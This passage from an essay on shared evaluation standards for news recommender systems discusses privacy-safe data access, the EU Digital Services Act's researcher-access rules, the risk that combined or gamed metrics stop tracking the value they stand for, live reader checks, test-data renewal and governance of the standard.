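The publishers then need data for the test, including display probabilities, declared interests and full survey records, which existing news datasets lack. The data must cover a period that includes an election.

Publishing such records would be risky, because a record of someone's political reading is more sensitive than a list of films, and even film ratings raised privacy problems for Netflix. The company had removed names and altered some ratings and dates, but two researchers showed that some customers might still be identifiable from the films they had rated. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, Netflix cancelled a planned second contest because it feared the legal consequences.

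The publishers can avoid much of this risk by keeping their logs in-house. Researchers would develop their systems on a small public dataset from volunteers, then submit the code. Each publisher would run the code on its full logs and return only the scores. Each publisher should also limit the number of submissions, since someone who can request thousands of slightly different scores may be able to work out facts about individuals.

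Keeping the data private has two drawbacks. Outsiders can't check it for mistakes, so at least one independent auditor needs access. Publishers would also have to withhold scores for very small groups of readers, who may be the ones a recommender serves worst. Publishers could combine results from several rounds until a group is large enough to report.

### Platform data under EU law

Many people get their news from social media platforms, which are unlikely to join a voluntary standard. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to these platforms' data. It applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not help researchers get data from newspapers.

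The article gives researchers two routes to platform data. They can ask a platform for publicly accessible data, such as posts and their engagement figures. For data that isn't public, such as what a feed showed to different groups, they apply to the national regulator where the platform is based. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can protect the data, and make their results freely available to the public. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or assess what platforms do about them. These risks include harm to elections, public debate and mental well-being, so a study of whether a feed leaves voters misinformed could qualify.

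Progress has been slow. The detailed rules for non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025, so that route was little more than a year old in December 2026. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too difficult, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. None of the datasets or experiments described so far came through Article 40.

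The law is a poor basis for a reusable public dataset. A regulator approves researchers for one project, so a second team would need its own approval. Approved researchers must keep the data secure and publish their findings, but Article 40 gives them no right to republish the underlying records. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek also doubt that the law covers building alternative recommenders.

A shared protocol fits these rules better because several teams could apply separately, follow the same written procedure and publish comparable scores without sharing data. As Trattner (2026) explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Article 38 of the Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Researchers could use that version as a baseline and compare each platform's personalised feed with it.

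### Fixing the procedure and the floors

The regional newspaper's protocol sheet can serve as a first draft of the procedure. The six publishers should fix the parts that affect comparability, such as the split, the candidate articles and the accuracy measure, but each may keep its own list length because a newsletter and an app need different ones. Shared software helps with this, as in the toolkit by Heitz and colleagues, which lets editors enter their own target for party mentions. Before the publishers release the standard, two teams should independently test the same recommender from the written instructions, because a difference in their scores would show that the instructions are incomplete.

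The publishers also need several measures, because any single one will miss something. It is tempting to add the measures together. To choose their settings, Sun and colleagues used

score = 0.4 × accuracy − 0.3 × topic divergence − 0.3 × locality divergence

after rescaling each part. Under this formula, a system can lose 0.3 points of accuracy and make up for it by reducing one divergence by 0.4. That may be a sensible way to tune an experiment, but in a standard it would let a very balanced feed that nobody wants to read come first. The accuracy floors in the newspaper's sheet prevent this. The standard might add another requirement, that the share of readers who call the selection misleading must not rise.

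People also need to read the recommendations. During the pilot for the POPROX experiment, the language model rewrote the preview of an article about a woman's death to link it to a change of leadership at the retailer 7-Eleven, presenting both as stories of "determination". The team had initially chosen a looser setting based on an automatic score, and tightened it after test readers pointed out examples like this one.

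### When the measure becomes the target

The most serious objection to a published measure is that it becomes less reliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law).

Part of the effect is statistical and happens even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a measure has a correlation of 0.4 with the value it stands for, and both are normally distributed. The top scorer among ten systems will, on average, be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the measure but only 0.62 above the mean on the value. With 100 systems, the figures are 2.51 and 1.00. More competition still produces a better system, but the gap between its score and how well it serves the value grows.

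The effect is worse if developers find a way to raise the score without serving the value. An article about an opinion poll typically names all four parties once. A feed of ten such articles would have a perfect score for equal attention, but readers would learn nothing about any party's plans. If many teams discovered this, the correlation between the score and how informed readers are could fall to zero or become negative.

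Publishers without a value measure usually optimise clicks, which are as easy to exploit, but that doesn't show that the new measure will stay useful. To guard against exploitation, the standard can include an outcome that developers do not control and drop any measure that stops predicting it. For example, the publishers might test readers' knowledge of the parties' plans with questions written after the teams have submitted their systems. A feed full of poll stories would then do badly. The standard would need new questions every time, because developers would soon optimise for a published quiz.

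### Checking with readers

The periodic live check provides this outcome. It should include systems with very different scores. The 2017 job recommendation contest instead invited only the top 25 teams from the offline phase to a live phase, in which 18 of them sent recommendations to more than 900,000 users of the job network XING, according to *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab*. Choosing only the highest scorers is sensible for finding a winner, but the live systems then have similar scores, which makes it hard to tell whether the offline score predicts anything. It also excludes systems that gave up accuracy for another goal.

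Sharing the check reduces the number of readers each publisher has to ask. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires asking roughly 19,200 readers per group, or 3,200 per group for each of six publishers. A 5-point difference would require 12,800 per group from each, which a regional newspaper might still manage. Pooling assumes that the systems affect readers of all six in roughly the same way, so the publishers should also report separate results, even if these are imprecise.

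POPROX could do the same for a US standard if it grows. Its documentation gives an eventual target of about 10,000 subscribers. In the 2025 experiment, 23% of readers answered at least one survey. At that rate, 10,000 subscribers split into three groups would provide about 770 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points, though fewer readers would answer any particular question. The readers would still be American volunteers who like newsletters. A team testing social media ranking systems, such as those in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, would need social media users instead.

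### Renewing the test data

To stop teams from fitting their systems to the answers, Netflix split the withheld ratings into two halves without revealing which was which. The public leaderboard showed scores on one half, and the other half decided the prize. The runners-up had the better leaderboard score (0.8553 to 0.8554, where lower is better), but both teams scored 0.8567 on the hidden half, so the prize went to the team that had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

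News allows an even safer method, because teams can submit their systems before anyone has written the test articles. The publishers might close submissions on 1 May and use the following two weeks of visits as the test, so no system could have learned from them. Afterwards, the publishers could release whatever records they can share without compromising privacy, for teams to use in development, and run the next test on a new period.

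Collecting new data also partly addresses the objection that people's values change. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be well, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. A recommender tested on data from those two weeks would score well for doing this.

New data alone would not solve this, since next year's log will contain similar episodes. The standard should also test whether a recommender follows an explicit correction. Trattner proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears. In the news standard, a volunteer could ask for no unsolicited disaster videos for 30 days, then open one article about a flood on day 10. The test would count the disaster videos recommended between days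 11 and 30 and compare that with the count for a similar reader who had made no request. A system that resumed recommending disaster videos because the volunteer opened the flood article would fail. This measures how well a system responds to change without assuming that preferences are fixed. It covers only people who use the controls, so surveys are still needed to represent everyone else.

### Who may change the rules

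Someone must be able to correct a faulty measure or add a new party, but publishers would be tempted to change rules that make them look bad. The six publishers should therefore name a small board of editors, researchers and readers, and publish its members' interests and votes. The board could correct labelling errors at any time but change measures, floors and references only between rounds. Readers should have enough votes to block a change in the value or its interpretation, since the standard is meant to serve them.

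After each change to the protocol, the board should rerun the old systems under the new rules and publish their old and new scores. Otherwise nobody could tell whether next year's recommenders had improved or the test had become easier.

The board also needs a budget that outlasts one grant. TREC, which was backed by a permanent agency, cost about $1.5 million a year on average. NewsREEL's live test lasted four years. A standard for six publishers would be much smaller, but someone would still have to label articles, write new questions and answer complaints, even in years without an election.
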